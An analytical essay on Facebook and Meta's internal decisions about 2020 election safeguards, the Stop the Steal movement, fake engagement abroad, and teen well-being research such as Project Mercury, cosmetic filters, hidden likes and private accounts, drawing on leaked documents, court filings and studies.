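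Zuckerberg considered this tool in April 2020, the same month he declined to remove the downstream term from all feed ranking. He initially limited the strength of the demotion because of its effect on MSI, and later allowed full strength only in an emergency. When the data scientist raised it again in September, John Hegeman, the head of the news feed, was sympathetic but said it would mean "relitigating a prior decision".

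Another measure raised posts from publishers to which Facebook gave high "News Ecosystem Quality" scores and lowered posts from those with low scores. Zuckerberg postponed it in October because he was wary of changing people's news sources just before the vote, and Facebook introduced it on 7 November. Publishers with low scores supplied up to 70% of the posts from pages that attacked the election's legitimacy.

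The team also tried to slow the growth of political groups. Until October, a single user may have been able to send up to 2,250 group invitations a day, though the committee's staff received conflicting figures. Facebook cut the limit to 100. In an earlier case, 500 users had sent 70,000 invitations to groups that spread false claims about vaccines, and a policy executive recalled that Sandberg had been a "hard 'no'" on limiting them. Facebook also stopped recommending political groups to Americans. It had good evidence for doing so, since 14.6% of its political group recommendations were for groups it later removed for breaking the rules, compared with 0.8% of its recommendations for other groups.

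Many integrity staff wanted to keep some of these limits after the election, according to Michigan Public's *How the 'Stop the Steal' movement outwitted Facebook* (2021). One candidate was the limit on deep reshares. A data scientist had estimated in 2019 that it would cut political misinformation by 25% in links and by half in photos. Stone, the company's spokesman, said the limit was too blunt for regular use because it reduced harmless posts just as much.

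### From the vote to the riot

Election day passed without a major incident. That night, supporters of Donald Trump started a Facebook group called Stop the Steal, based on the false claim that his opponents were stealing the election. It gained more than 360,000 members in under a day. Facebook removed it on 5 November because of calls for violence. The company had no rule against falsely claiming that an election was stolen, so staff had to rely on the "spirit" of its policies. They didn't apply that reasoning to the groups that succeeded it. Of 321 Stop the Steal groups that staff reviewed in November, Facebook acted against 43.

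Chakrabarti thought the wave of false claims could prove as serious for the company as Russia's interference in 2016. In feedback to the human resources department in January 2021, he wrote that he had proposed a working group to study it and that Rosen had refused, because even a study would "just create momentum and expectation for action". This account comes only from Chakrabarti, who had fallen out with Rosen, his superior. But Brian Fishman, who ran policy on dangerous organisations, also remembered no such study before 6 January.

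Fishman told the committee that many people sincerely believed the false claims, and that Facebook could not have banned the claims without silencing much of the American right, including politicians and publishers. But he wanted the company to act more forcefully against the groups. Their membership overlapped with that of banned militias, and Facebook already had a rule against conspiracy networks that encouraged violence but chose not to apply it.

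By early December, Facebook's measurements of violent incitement had returned to pre-election levels, and the company began to switch off its emergency measures. It did so unevenly, as the dates for six of them show.

| Measure | On | Off | After 6 January |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proportional demotion of likely incitement | 26 October | 3 December | Back on until 25 January |
| Freeze on comments in groups with much hate speech and incitement | Late October | 1 December | Back on until 29 January |
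| Demotion of people who repeatedly shared false posts | 5 November | 3 December | Back on from 14 to 29 January |
| Demotion of low-quality news publishers | 7 November | 10 December | Back on from 13 January to 16 February |
| Limit on group invitations | Mid-October | 16 December | Back on for a time |
| No recommendations of political groups | 20 October | Stayed on | Became permanent |

Michigan Public reported that the invitation limits stayed in place, but the December date is based on Facebook's own list of measures and a briefing it gave the committee's staff. The staff counted at least 34 measures that Facebook switched off in December. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported, from a leaked spreadsheet, that Facebook rolled back up to 22 measures at some point after the election.

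On 3 December executives discussed a request from Senator Richard Blumenthal to keep the protections until Georgia's runoff election on 5 January. They held that a state election did not qualify. On 8 December an employee noted that the company had mistakenly turned off three measures too early, including the freeze on comments. The company left them off because the error was "not likely to be obvious" and correcting it wasn't "worth the risk".

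Rosen announced the breakup of the civic integrity team on 2 December, in the middle of this process. Its members moved into Central Integrity, a larger organisation that he also ran. Some would work on long-term responses to harm, some on tools, and others on monitoring. Several members left the company around then. Chakrabarti was on leave at the time and was expected to look for another role. He left the company in autumn 2021.

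Few people inside Facebook expected the violence that followed. On 7 December its security staff judged that the protests were "losing momentum". Fishman grew worried after New Year and asked on 5 January for a crisis centre to be ready the next day. On 6 January a crowd broke into the Capitol to stop Congress from certifying Trump's defeat. Users were reporting posts for incitement at about seven times the previous week's hourly rate, according to Good Morning America. *In internal messages, Facebook staff faulted company over Jan. 6 insurrection* (Riley, 2021) reported that managers approved further measures at emergency meetings after rioters started entering the building. That day an employee complained on the message board that "leadership overrides research based policy decisions". On 11 January Facebook began removing posts containing the phrase "Stop the Steal".

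### The internal review of Stop the Steal

In March 2021 an internal task force posted a review of how Facebook had handled the movement. BuzzFeed News reported on the review in April, then published its text after many employees lost access. A company spokesperson said the review's writers had shared it widely by accident and restricted it themselves.

The task force found that 67% of members of Stop the Steal groups had joined through invitations, and that 0.3% of inviters sent 30% of the invitations. In the largest group, 137 people had each invited more than 500 others, and 88 of them also ran other Stop the Steal groups. But the other third of members had joined without an invitation, and 82% of inviters had invited fewer than ten people. So a small core was organising a movement that also had popular support.

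Facebook's rules did not fit this combination. Staff had judged each group and post separately, and individual posts often broke no rule even when hate and threats surrounded them. The rules on coordinated activity targeted fake accounts, but most of the people running these groups used their real identities. "We have little policy around coordinated authentic harm," the task force wrote. It also wrote that in November staff could not tell an organised campaign from frightened people exercising free speech. Staff later used what they had learned against a successor movement, the Patriot Party, which never grew as large.

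The review said that the movements had helped incite the Capitol riot, which Michigan Public misread as an acknowledgement that Facebook itself "helped incite the Capitol Insurrection". The findings are still hard to reconcile with Sandberg's claim, days after the riot, that people had largely organised it on platforms without Facebook's ability to stop hate. *Insiders' View of the January 6th Committee's Social Media Investigation*, an essay by committee investigators in Just Security, quotes her remark and concludes that many platforms, including Facebook, were used to orchestrate the attack.

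### What the measures did to the news people saw

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) estimated how much the emergency changes affected exposure to unreliable news in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* They used Meta's data on views of links to more than a thousand news outlets over about a year around the election. They classed outlets as trustworthy or untrustworthy using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades news sources. Between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021, the untrustworthy outlets' share of news views was about 24% lower than at other times. Ratings from another company, NewsGuard, gave similar results.

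The 24% drop comes from comparing one period with another, without a control group, so other events could have affected it. According to the paper, false stories may have surged after the election, in which case the measures had a larger effect than the 24% suggests. The demotion of low-quality publishers can't account for the whole drop by itself, because it was off for about five weeks of the period, from 10 December to 13 January.

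They criticized *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), an experiment by Andrew Guess and colleagues from the same election research project as the experiment on like-minded sources. Princeton SPIA (2023) reports a sample of 23,000 consenting users on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, some of them saw the newest posts first, while the others kept the usual algorithm. On Facebook, the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% smaller with the algorithm than with the newest-first feed. The type of feed had no significant effect on polarization or other key attitudes.

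Facebook changed its usual algorithm during the experiment, and the 2023 paper did not report these emergency measures. A rough calculation shows how much they could have affected the result. If the share of untrustworthy content in the newest-first feed is set to 100, the share with the algorithm was about 59, or 41% lower. If the emergency measures had reduced the algorithm's share by 24% throughout the experiment, it would have been about 78 without them (59 ÷ 0.76), which is only 22% lower than the newest-first feed. Since the drop covered only the last 51 of the experiment's 91 days, about 32% is more plausible.

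These figures are only a guide, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently. But they suggest that even without the emergency measures, the algorithm would probably have shown people less untrustworthy content than a newest-first feed, though by a smaller margin than originally found.

Guess and his co-authors replied in a letter published alongside the criticism in *Science*, according to Courthouse News. Their original paper had already acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results. That caveat protects the comparison between the two groups, since both were chosen at random and studied over the same three months. It is a weaker defence of general claims about Facebook's algorithm, because readers of the paper had no way to know that the company had temporarily altered it. Meta funded the study and supplied 12 of its co-authors, though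 it had no right to approve the paper before publication, as University College Dublin noted. The company was therefore well placed to tell the academics what had changed.

### Haugen's explanation and Meta's

Haugen had been the lead product manager for civic misinformation, according to her written Senate testimony, *Statement of Frances Haugen* (2021). In a television interview in October 2021, she said Facebook had switched the safeguards off after the election "to prioritize growth over safety". She saw the team's breakup as more evidence that safety had been a temporary priority. According to *Whistleblower to Senate*, Clegg called it "ludicrous" to suggest that switching off the safeguards and disbanding the team had contributed to the riot.

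Meta said it had spread the team's work and lessons across the rest of the integrity organisation. In a memo to staff, *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, Facebook compared the emergency measures to closing all of a town's roads because of a threat in one neighbourhood. It said it had ended them only after careful analysis showed a return to more normal conditions. Rosen (2021), in *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day*, added that many of the measures had stayed in place until the inauguration and that responsibility for the riot lay with the people who broke the law and those who incited them.

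Executives had been planning the breakup since the summer, and Chakrabarti himself had commented on the proposals, so the quiet election did not prompt it. The timing therefore gives Haugen less support than it seems to. But spreading the team's lessons was not Rosen's only aim. While the plans were still secret, he assured Hegeman that the news feed team's "rocky relationship" with civic integrity was among his main concerns.

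Later events are better evidence for her. By the 2022 midterm elections, about 60 people at Meta worked mainly on elections, while others divided their time, according to Editor & Publisher's *As midterms loom, elections are no longer top priority for Meta CEO*. A midterm may need fewer people than a presidential election during a pandemic. But Chakrabarti noticed that Meta's published plans included no temporary ranking changes, which he called "a big step backwards from 2020" in a comment quoted by Accountable Tech's *Facebook Election Backsliding*. If Meta had absorbed the team's lessons, its plans should have included these changes, since they were the most effective kind of measure.

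Meta was right that its incitement metrics had fallen when it decided to switch measures off, but those metrics were a poor guide to Stop the Steal. Staff had warned before the election that the software missed much of the hate and incitement in group comments, and that members of the worst groups rarely reported one another. Incitement could also continue inside a few hundred groups while falling across the platform as a whole.

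Ending the limit on group invitations is the clearest case of Facebook putting growth first. The committee's staff found that Facebook ended the limit in December because it was slowing the growth of groups, and assessed its effects only in February. The assessment found that lower limits cut accepted invitations by 16% to 29% and the number of people joining groups by 3% to 5%, with no significant effect on the outcomes that Facebook's staff cared about most. But it also noted that the limit had held back 400 people in the first Stop the Steal group on 4 November and 250 the next day. Facebook's growth team asked "urgently" that month to end all the emergency measures on groups.

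Politics explains most other decisions better than profit does. The committee's investigators wrote in Just Security that they had expected to find platforms holding back to protect their revenue, but had found little direct evidence of this in the 2020 election. Advocates of strong measures more often met political resistance. Tom Cunningham, a data scientist who left Facebook in December 2020, wrote that he had seen the company weaken or kill a dozen proposals to measure content quality, because they affected conservatives more or because it could not present them as what users wanted.

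Nobody can show that keeping the measures would have prevented the riot. Stop the Steal groups were already spreading rapidly in November, when most of the measures were on, and the first group reached its full size while the invitation limit was in force. This seriously weakens the claim that the December decisions caused the riot. Haugen also made a more careful argument, telling reporters that the issue was whether Facebook had exposed the public to "greater risk than was necessary". The evidence supports her on that point, because the company ended one relevant limit for the sake of growth and knowingly left three others off after a mistake.

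### Sophie Zhang and fake engagement abroad

Early in 2020, Facebook staff rated the risk of deceptive activity by domestic groups in the American election "very high", because the company was doing nothing about it. Sophie Zhang, a data scientist at Facebook, had been finding such activity in other countries since 2018. Her team dealt with fake likes, comments and shares, mostly from commercial spammers, and she looked for political uses of them largely on her own initiative. She says she found networks that manipulated politics or harassed opponents in 25 countries.

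During part of the summer of 2018, about 78% of the likes on Honduran President Juan Orlando Hernández's posts did not come from real people. The person who ran his official page also directly controlled hundreds of the fakes behind those likes. Most were Facebook pages, which are meant for businesses and organisations, given human names and photographs to look like personal accounts. Facebook had a team that looked for fake accounts, but no team that looked for fake pages.

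Facebook took 11 months to act on Zhang's warnings that the president of Honduras had fake supporters on the platform. Nobody had told her the fake supporters could stay, but no one was clearly responsible for handling her warnings. In Azerbaijan, she found the ruling party using thousands of fake pages to harass the opposition. Facebook eventually banned that network too, but it returned and was still active in June 2021.

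Zhang blamed haphazard management and a concern for publicity more than malice. The company ranked problems by volume, so a campaign that mattered greatly in a small country looked minor next to ordinary spam. According to Zhang, Rosen said that limited staff had to concentrate on Western democracies and on foreign threats from countries such as Russia and Iran. Facebook had to set some priorities, and it did act elsewhere. In 2021 it told its staff that it had disrupted more than 150 covert influence operations since 2017. But its profits gave it some choice about how many people to hire for this work.

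Facebook fired Zhang in September 2020. She turned down a $64,000 severance payment that would have barred her from criticising the company, and posted a 7,800-word account on its message board. Facebook removed the post and then got her web host to take down a copy. Most of the public evidence on these cases comes from her, and she did not see how executives weighed her warnings against everyone else's. By Zhang's account, managers in the Honduras case left a campaign running for months without ever refusing to stop it, so looking only for decisions that overruled staff would miss this kind of failure.

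## Well-being research and decisions about teenagers, 2019–2021

### Project Mercury

In late 2019 Meta's researchers designed an experiment, code-named Project Mercury, to find out how the company's apps affected users. They planned to ask randomly chosen users to give up Facebook and Instagram for a month, and to compare them with users who carried on as normal. Working with the survey firm Nielsen, they would measure well-being, polarization, news consumption and everyday social contact through surveys, company logs and data from participants' phones. The researchers thought the design was much better than that of outside studies, and described it as one of the company's first attempts to measure causal effects.

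In pilot tests, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison (judging oneself against others), according to slides from September 2020. Meta then stopped the project, saying internally that participants' answers reflected "the existing media narrative around the company".

These details come from *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief that school districts suing Meta filed to stop a federal judge from ending their case before trial. It quotes documents the districts obtained in discovery, including the pilot's result, but does not say how many people took part or how much better they felt. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) correctly presents the result as a finding about Facebook, while KSL's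 version of the same Reuters story, *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, court filings allege*, adds Instagram.

In *Social Media MDL Public Nuisance Order* (2026), the judge refused to end the case brought by Breathitt, one of the districts. The ruling means only that a jury could reasonably find for the district, not that the judge accepted its account. The plaintiffs filed partly unsealed versions of some of their exhibits in March 2026, according to the docket of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026).

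Some people inside Meta doubted the official explanation. Clegg asked whether the company could claim that the effect was "all due to media conditioning/perception". Another employee wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. A third worried about what would happen if Meta withheld bad results and they leaked, and compared this to tobacco companies that had known cigarettes were harmful.

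After the brief became public, Meta spokesman Stone replied that the company had been disappointed that the study failed to overcome "expectation effects", Fast Company reported. He wrote that such a result "doesn't show anything about the actual effect of using the platform".

### What expectations could explain

An expectation effect can arise in two ways. People who believe Facebook is bad for them may really feel better once they stop using it, as some patients do after a sugar pill. Or they may feel no different but give the answer they think the researchers want. Every deactivation study has this weakness because participants know they have left Facebook. Mercury's design was especially exposed because the comparison group carried on as normal, so only the group that left had a reason to expect a change.

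So Stone had a point. The study couldn't show how much of the improvement came from leaving Facebook and how much from believing that leaving would help. But this weakness was as obvious in late 2019, when Meta thought the study worth running, as after the results came in, and it doesn't show that Facebook is harmless.

That same autumn, Meta was helping academics run a much larger experiment that dealt with the problem better. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow et al., 2025) studied American adults who used one of the two apps for at least 15 minutes a day. The researchers offered a randomly chosen 27% of participants $150 to stay off the app for the six weeks before the 2020 election, and offered the rest $25 to stay off for only the first of those weeks. Both groups therefore knew they were in a deactivation study and had some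 reason to expect to feel better.

Afterwards, participants said how often in the previous four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. The researchers combined the answers into one index and measured the change in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's scores vary.

| | Facebook | Instagram |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Users in the experiment | 19,857 | 15,585 |
| Users who completed the final survey | 17,802 | 13,480 |
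| Improvement in emotional state | 0.060 standard deviations | 0.041 standard deviations |
| p-value for this result alone | Below 0.001 | 0.016 |
| After adjusting for all 61 outcomes studied | 0.002 | 0.139 |
| Where the change would move the median user | 52.4th percentile | 51.6th percentile |

A low p-value means chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large. After the adjustment, the Facebook result still met the researchers' threshold of 0.05, but the Instagram result did not.

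Both effects are small, equivalent on average to 3.8% of people answering that they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". A typical psychological treatment, such as mindfulness training, improves well-being by 0.27 standard deviations, more than four times the Facebook effect.

Allcott and colleagues could not rule out that participants' expectations had influenced their answers. The group that stayed away for longer might have expected more benefit, and the extra $125 it received could have improved participants' mood a little. However, leaving Instagram helped women aged 18 to 24 most, by 0.111 standard deviations, while the Facebook effect came mainly from people over 35. A general belief that social media is unhealthy would not obviously produce that pattern. But the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, and young women may have had particular expectations of Instagram.

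The experiment could also have missed some harm. People who left Instagram spent just as much time on their phones, because they moved to other apps. The study therefore compared Instagram with its substitutes, and could not detect any harm that Instagram shares with TikTok or YouTube. It also could not show what would happen if a whole group of friends left together.

Seven earlier experiments, each with a break of at least a week, had found improvements ranging from 0.02 standard deviations among 151 people to 0.47 among 140. Their average was 0.11 when the more precise studies counted for more. Samples that small cannot measure small effects. For an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 0.06 standard deviations at the usual threshold, an experiment needs about this many people in each group:

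2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.06² ≈ 4,400

If Mercury's pilot was small, as pilots usually are, it could not have settled whether Facebook caused harm. The sensible next step was a bigger study with a better comparison group, but Meta cancelled it. Later evidence suggests that the pilot's result was in the right direction, though the effect on adults is probably small. It is weak evidence about teenagers, since everyone in the academic experiment was at least 18. Meta had less control over that experiment than over Mercury. The experiment was part of the same research project as the 2020 feed experiments, so the company could not block publication.

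The districts also accuse Meta of lying to Congress. Senators had asked the company in writing whether it could determine if heavier use among teenage girls had "any correlation" with signs of depression or anxiety, and in December 2020 it answered no. Mercury does not prove that answer false, because the quoted result was not about teenage girls. But a 2017 internal document had listed increased anxiety among the known negative effects of social media on teenagers, and in a 2019 study young people had blamed Instagram for their anxiety and depression. The company's unqualified "no" gave the senators a misleading picture of what it had learned.

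Meta had been selective about other research too. In 2018 its researchers surveyed 20,000 American Facebook users about "problematic use", meaning that people felt guilty or out of control and that their sleep, relationships, parenting or productivity suffered. They found severe problems in 3.1% and mild ones in 55%. The company published the 3.1% and called it an upper bound. A 2019 survey of 42,000 people in several countries, with revised questions, produced 12.5%, which the districts say Meta never disclosed. The higher figure shows that the estimate depended heavily on how researchers asked, which makes "upper bound" hard to defend. It doesn't show that the problem was growing, because the questions and the countries had changed.

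### Cosmetic-surgery filters

In October 2019, Meta temporarily banned face-altering Instagram filters that imitated plastic surgery. Zuckerberg's decision to lift the ban is the clearest case of him personally overruling advice about teenagers.

Massachusetts, which sued Meta in state court in 2023, reconstructed the dispute from internal emails. In November 2019 Margaret Gould Stewart, the vice-president for product design, asked the heads of Instagram and Facebook to support a lasting ban on the filters on both apps. Everyone agreed until Andrew Bosworth, another senior executive, wrote that Zuckerberg might want to review the plan because Zuckerberg questioned whether the filters did real harm. Karina Newton, Instagram's head of policy, replied that teenage girls were by far the main users and that worrying about being "paternalistic" undermined the seriousness of the subject. Vishal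 Shah, Instagram's vice-president of product, also favoured a ban, though he called the decision especially challenging because of the effect on usage.

Staff circulated a briefing for a meeting with Zuckerberg on 2 April 2020, but the meeting never took place. According to Massachusetts, Zuckerberg rejected the ban by email on 1 April, writing that there was clear demand for the filters and that he had seen "no data" showing harm. Meta lifted the temporary ban in May but kept the filters out of Instagram's recommendations. TheWrap's *Mark Zuckerberg Defends Instagram Age Checks at Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial* describes Mosseri as reversing the ban with Zuckerberg's support, but in the emails the plaintiffs quote, Zuckerberg gives the instruction.

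A large majority of the outside experts (18 according to the school districts, 21 according to Massachusetts) recommended banning the filters, and the briefing warned that children were particularly vulnerable. An internal review of outside research linked altered selfies to body dissatisfaction and eating disorders. This evidence justified concern, but the link does not establish cause, since people who already dislike their appearance may be more likely to alter their photographs.

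Zuckerberg relied on this weakness in his 2026 testimony. Fortune (2026) reported that in a deposition shown to a New Mexico jury, he said the "anecdotal examples" people gave him had not convinced him. In Los Angeles, he defended users' freedom to express themselves and called removing the filters altogether "paternalistic", according to WYSU (2026).

His staff had collected more than the word "anecdotal" suggests, but he was right that the case rested mainly on expert judgement and outside studies. Meta was better placed than anyone to collect direct evidence. Instead of lifting the ban for everyone, it could have restored the filters for a random group of adults, surveyed them and a control group, and decided about teenagers afterwards.

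Zuckerberg may have cared mainly about expression, but his advisers also raised commercial concerns in writing. A document prepared for the decision listed "competitiveness/growth" as a consideration and warned that any restriction would probably reduce engagement if people went elsewhere. Another witness said that banning popular filters "would have felt like a competitive loss".

Meta told the Los Angeles Times (2023) that it banned filters that "directly promote" cosmetic surgery. Massachusetts said that filters imitating the results of surgery were still available, including to young users. Both statements can be true, because a filter can narrow someone's nose without advertising an operation. In Los Angeles, Zuckerberg denied that Instagram offered cosmetic-surgery-style filters, according to Good Morning America (2026). He may have meant that Meta did not create them itself, since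 Fortune (2026) reported that the revised policy allowed beauty filters but that Meta did not make its own. A ban on such filters for teenagers came only in 2026.

### Hidden like counts

The evidence for Project Daisy was stronger in one respect because Meta had tested the change on its own users. Massachusetts describes two versions. "Pure Daisy" hid like counts on everyone else's posts, while "Popular Daisy" left them visible on posts by some accounts with large followings. Both reduced the bad feelings that came from seeing heavily liked posts, and the pure version worked better. Teenagers and adults compared their likes with other people's less often.

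This was good evidence about social comparison but weaker evidence about depression or body image, because the link between comparison and those problems came from other research rather than from Daisy's results.

Besides the 1% loss in advertising revenue, hiding likes reduced the time people spent on the app by 0.29%, according to the districts' brief. Zuckerberg wrote that there was "something nice about not quantifying" likes, but he was unconvinced that hiding them completely would be positive. Staff noted that Instagram would need stronger evidence than it had presented at a February 2020 review with him.

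Researchers' support for Daisy seems to have grown after their tentative recommendation in March 2020. Massachusetts alleges that by October they were recommending a launch outright, and one document ranked Daisy among the clearest things Meta could do for well-being on Instagram. One employee wrote that if the company could not launch Daisy with this much research behind it, she doubted it could launch any broad change for users' well-being. Someone on the growth side answered the general complaint with "It's a social comparison app, fucking get used to it". In late 2020, Meta cut the funding of the team behind the project.

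In May 2021, Meta released an option to hide like counts, but almost nobody turned it on. An internal document from that August reported that 0.72% of people hid the counts when they had to opt in. When Meta hid the counts by default and let people restore them, 35% left them hidden, almost 50 times the share who opted in.

Massachusetts rightly argues from these figures that making the feature optional was close to not launching it. But the figures also support Meta's public explanation that people disagreed about the feature, since about 65% of those who started with hidden counts brought them back. Meta could have hidden the counts by default for teenagers and let them turn the counts back on. That would have helped many of the people who worried most about likes, with a much smaller downside than a change for everyone.

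Two other projects met similar resistance. In one, a team built software to recognise posts likely to make people feel worse about their appearance, so that Instagram could recommend fewer of them to vulnerable users. Its researchers found that such posts made up 57% of what Instagram's Explore page recommended to the most exposed tenth of teenagers. A former employee testified that Mosseri did not approve the project and that the data scientist and the engineer working on it resigned. The link between these posts and users' feelings was again a correlation, but a test would have shown whether recommending fewer of them helped.

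The other was "Take a Break", a reminder to stop after a long session. The team could not test turning it on by default for new teenage users. Leadership regarded this as a "one-way door", a feature that Meta could not later remove without looking bad. The company launched it as an option in 2021 and announced that over 90% of teenagers who set the reminder kept it on. The districts put its adoption rate at 0.45%.

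### Private accounts for teenagers

Mosseri told CBS in June 2019 that Instagram would make changes that reduced its use if they kept people safe. Instagram soon faced such a decision over private accounts for teenagers, which show posts only to followers the owner has approved.

That autumn a Meta researcher interviewed users in Los Angeles about unwanted contact. Sexual messages from strangers particularly upset them, and nearly all of them thought younger users should start with a private account. Some had expected a private account to block more unwanted contact than it did. The researcher recommended making every teenager's account private by default and limiting who could tag or mention them or send them group messages.

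Meta asked its growth team how making teenagers' accounts private by default would affect engagement. In early 2020 the team estimated that Meta would lose 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year. In April, leadership told the well-being researchers that it would not introduce new default settings for private accounts, and asked them for "a story that frames our decision that we've already made". One researcher wrote privately that Meta should "man up and default people". But on 3 April the researchers published an internal note endorsing the existing settings, arguing that contact with strangers was an important way for new users to make friends.

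The grounds were reasonable, since teenagers do meet people with shared interests online. But anyone who found only the note would conclude that the researchers had advised against the change, when their private messages show that they had wanted it. A written recommendation is weaker evidence of what staff believed if their superiors asked for it after making the decision.

Meta considered the change again in August 2020. The policy, legal, communications, privacy and well-being teams all recommended launching it immediately. Only the growth team disagreed. It forecast that the change would leave Instagram with 2.2% fewer daily teenage users after five years. Meta did not launch the change, overriding the five teams, and employees later wrote that "the growth impact was too high".

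The evidence of harm was strong because Meta could observe unwanted contact directly. Its staff estimated that making teenagers' accounts private by default would prevent 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day in Instagram's direct messages. They also found in 2020 that inappropriate interactions between adults and children were 38 times as common in those messages as on Facebook Messenger. The districts overstate this evidence when they multiply 5.4 million by 365 and accuse Meta of facilitating 1.9 billion unwanted interactions "between adults and minors". The estimate, as they quote it, covers all unwanted interactions, so it may include messages from other teenagers. It is also a forecast, and some teenagers would have switched their accounts back to public.

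When Meta did act, it went in stages.

| Date | Change | Who it covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2021 | Meta announced that adults could no longer message teenagers who did not follow them | Teenagers, where Meta knew or could predict both users' ages |
| 2021 | The private option came already selected on a sign-up screen | New users under 16 |
| End of 2024 | Private accounts by default | All teenagers, including existing users |

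Instagram's former head of safety and well-being, Vaishnavi Jayakumar, testified that the 2021 version was not a true default. A new user saw a screen offering a public or private account, with private already selected, and could change it with a tap. She said Meta knew this would produce fewer private accounts and chose it because of concerns about growth.

The message limits were also incomplete. In February 2022 staff found that half of all message requests to teenagers still came from adults. Instagram was not blocking senders who had never given their age or whose age it could not predict. An internal presentation described "many gaps in fulfilling our promise", but according to the districts Meta never corrected its public announcement.

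Some employees doubted that the 2021 version did any good. One wrote that it had a terrible impact on teenage engagement with "no detectable benefit on integrity metrics", and that Meta was only trying to please regulators so that they would not block an Instagram for children under 13. But because Meta had weakened the feature, it could not learn much from the results about the stronger version that staff had proposed. The company adopted most of that version about five years after the Los Angeles interviews.

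### The request for more staff

The teams responsible for well-being repeatedly asked for more engineers. In April 2019 David Ginsberg, a product vice-president, asked Zuckerberg to fund engineers to work on problematic use, loneliness and social comparison. He wrote that there was increasing scientific evidence that the company's apps had a negative effect on people's well-being on average. According to Massachusetts, Susan Li, a finance executive who later became chief financial officer, answered that leadership had declined the request.

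In August 2021 Instagram's well-being team again asked, through Clegg, for dedicated staff to work on problematic use, bullying, social connection, and suicide and self-injury. Clegg backed the request and forwarded it to Zuckerberg that month. He called the work "increasingly urgent" and "both under-staffed and fragmented". He warned that the company was not on track in any of the four areas because it lacked people to turn research into product changes.

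Massachusetts alleges that Zuckerberg did not reply for months. In October, after leaked slides about teenage girls and Instagram had caused a public outcry, Mosseri told Emily Dalton Smith, a product vice-president, that he was "really worried about this". She agreed, and wrote that well-being had received no new funding for 2022. That month Zuckerberg wrote publicly that it was "just not true" that Meta put profit over safety and well-being. Clegg wrote to Zuckerberg again in November with a smaller request. Li replied that staffing was too constrained.

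Clegg based this request on the claim that Meta already had research it was failing to use. Dalton Smith made the same point from the product side, writing that the company had made a lot of progress on research but not on "getting the research into product". This was a different kind of evidence from that in the disputes over filters and private accounts. No one had tested the remedy Clegg proposed, and more engineers would not necessarily have made teenagers safer.

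No senior executive in the quoted emails disputed the need. Li's objection was about resources, and every large company turns down some reasonable requests for staff. Nobody can say whether Meta treated well-being worse than other work without knowing what other teams asked for and received that year. The refusal still mattered more than a single product decision because it limited how many safety changes Meta could build.

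Clegg, who was responsible for making Meta's case to the public, was also concerned about the company's reputation. He told Zuckerberg in November that Meta needed the investment "to stand behind our external narrative of well-being on our apps".

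## Frances Haugen's documents and the company's answer, 2021

Frances Haugen, who left Facebook in May 2021, provided the slides about teenage girls that caused the outcry that autumn. She had degrees in computer engineering and business, and since 2006 had worked at Google, Pinterest, Yelp and finally Facebook, mostly on ranking and recommendation systems. In her statement to the Senate, Haugen wrote that she joined Facebook in 2019 because someone close to her "was radicalized online". She worked there on civic misinformation and later on counter-espionage.

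Before leaving the company, Haugen secretly copied internal files. CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint* puts the number at tens of thousands of documents, while other counts put it at about 1,300. The larger figure may count pages, since one Instagram slide deck alone has 66. The leaked Instagram files were mostly screen grabs saved as PDFs, according to Digital Wellbeing's *The Facebook Files on Instagram Harms* (2021), a psychologist's compilation of the slides.

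While Haugen was testifying, Facebook's spokesman Stone pointed out that she had never worked on Instagram or child safety. He was right that she had little first-hand knowledge of the research on those subjects. But staff had posted presentations of it on the company's internal message board, and readers can judge those slides without relying on her.

In September 2021, Haugen's lawyers filed complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates what companies tell investors. CBS News' *Whistleblower*, the transcript of her first recorded interview, calls the amount of private research she took unprecedented.

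| Date in 2021 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 13 September | The Wall Street Journal begins its "Facebook Files" series with cross-check |
| 14 September | The newspaper reports on the Instagram research |
| 26 September | Facebook's head of research publishes a rebuttal |
| 27 September | Instagram pauses its plan for a children's version |
| 29 September | Facebook releases two slide decks with its own notes |
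| 3 October | Haugen reveals her identity on television |
| 5 October | Haugen testifies to a Senate subcommittee, and Zuckerberg replies |
| 22 October | A consortium of news outlets begins publishing the "Facebook Papers" |

The lawyers filed at least eight complaints, each on a different subject. Three covered feed ranking, cross-check and the 2020 election. Another covered human trafficking and quoted an internal document from October 2019, in which investigators found that traffickers used Facebook's apps to recruit and exploit domestic workers. A complaint about violence abroad quoted staff who said Facebook had no software for recognising abuse in Hindi and Bengali, so it never flagged much of the anti-Muslim content in India.

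The complaint about hate speech, like much of the later argument over Instagram, depended on what the percentages were measured against. Facebook had boasted of proactively removing over 90% of the hate speech it identified, while staff estimated that it removed as little as 3% to 5% of all hate speech. These figures can both be true. If users write 1,000 hateful posts and Facebook removes 40, 38 of which it found before anyone reported them, its proactive rate is 95% but it has removed only 4% of the hateful posts. Rosen answered Haugen's interview with a different measure, prevalence, writing that hate speech was down to 0.05% of content views.

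### What the Instagram slides measured

*Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021) quoted a 2019 slide that read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." According to a March 2020 presentation it also quoted, 32% of teenage girls reported that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse.

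The slide comes from a deck called "Hard Life Moments", based on a survey of 22,410 Instagram users aged 13 to over 65 in six countries. According to Facebook's *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1*, each person answered six yes-or-no questions, chosen at random, about troubles they might have had in the past 30 days. These questions did not mention Instagram. The survey then picked one trouble the person had reported and asked whether Instagram had made it better, made it worse or had no impact.

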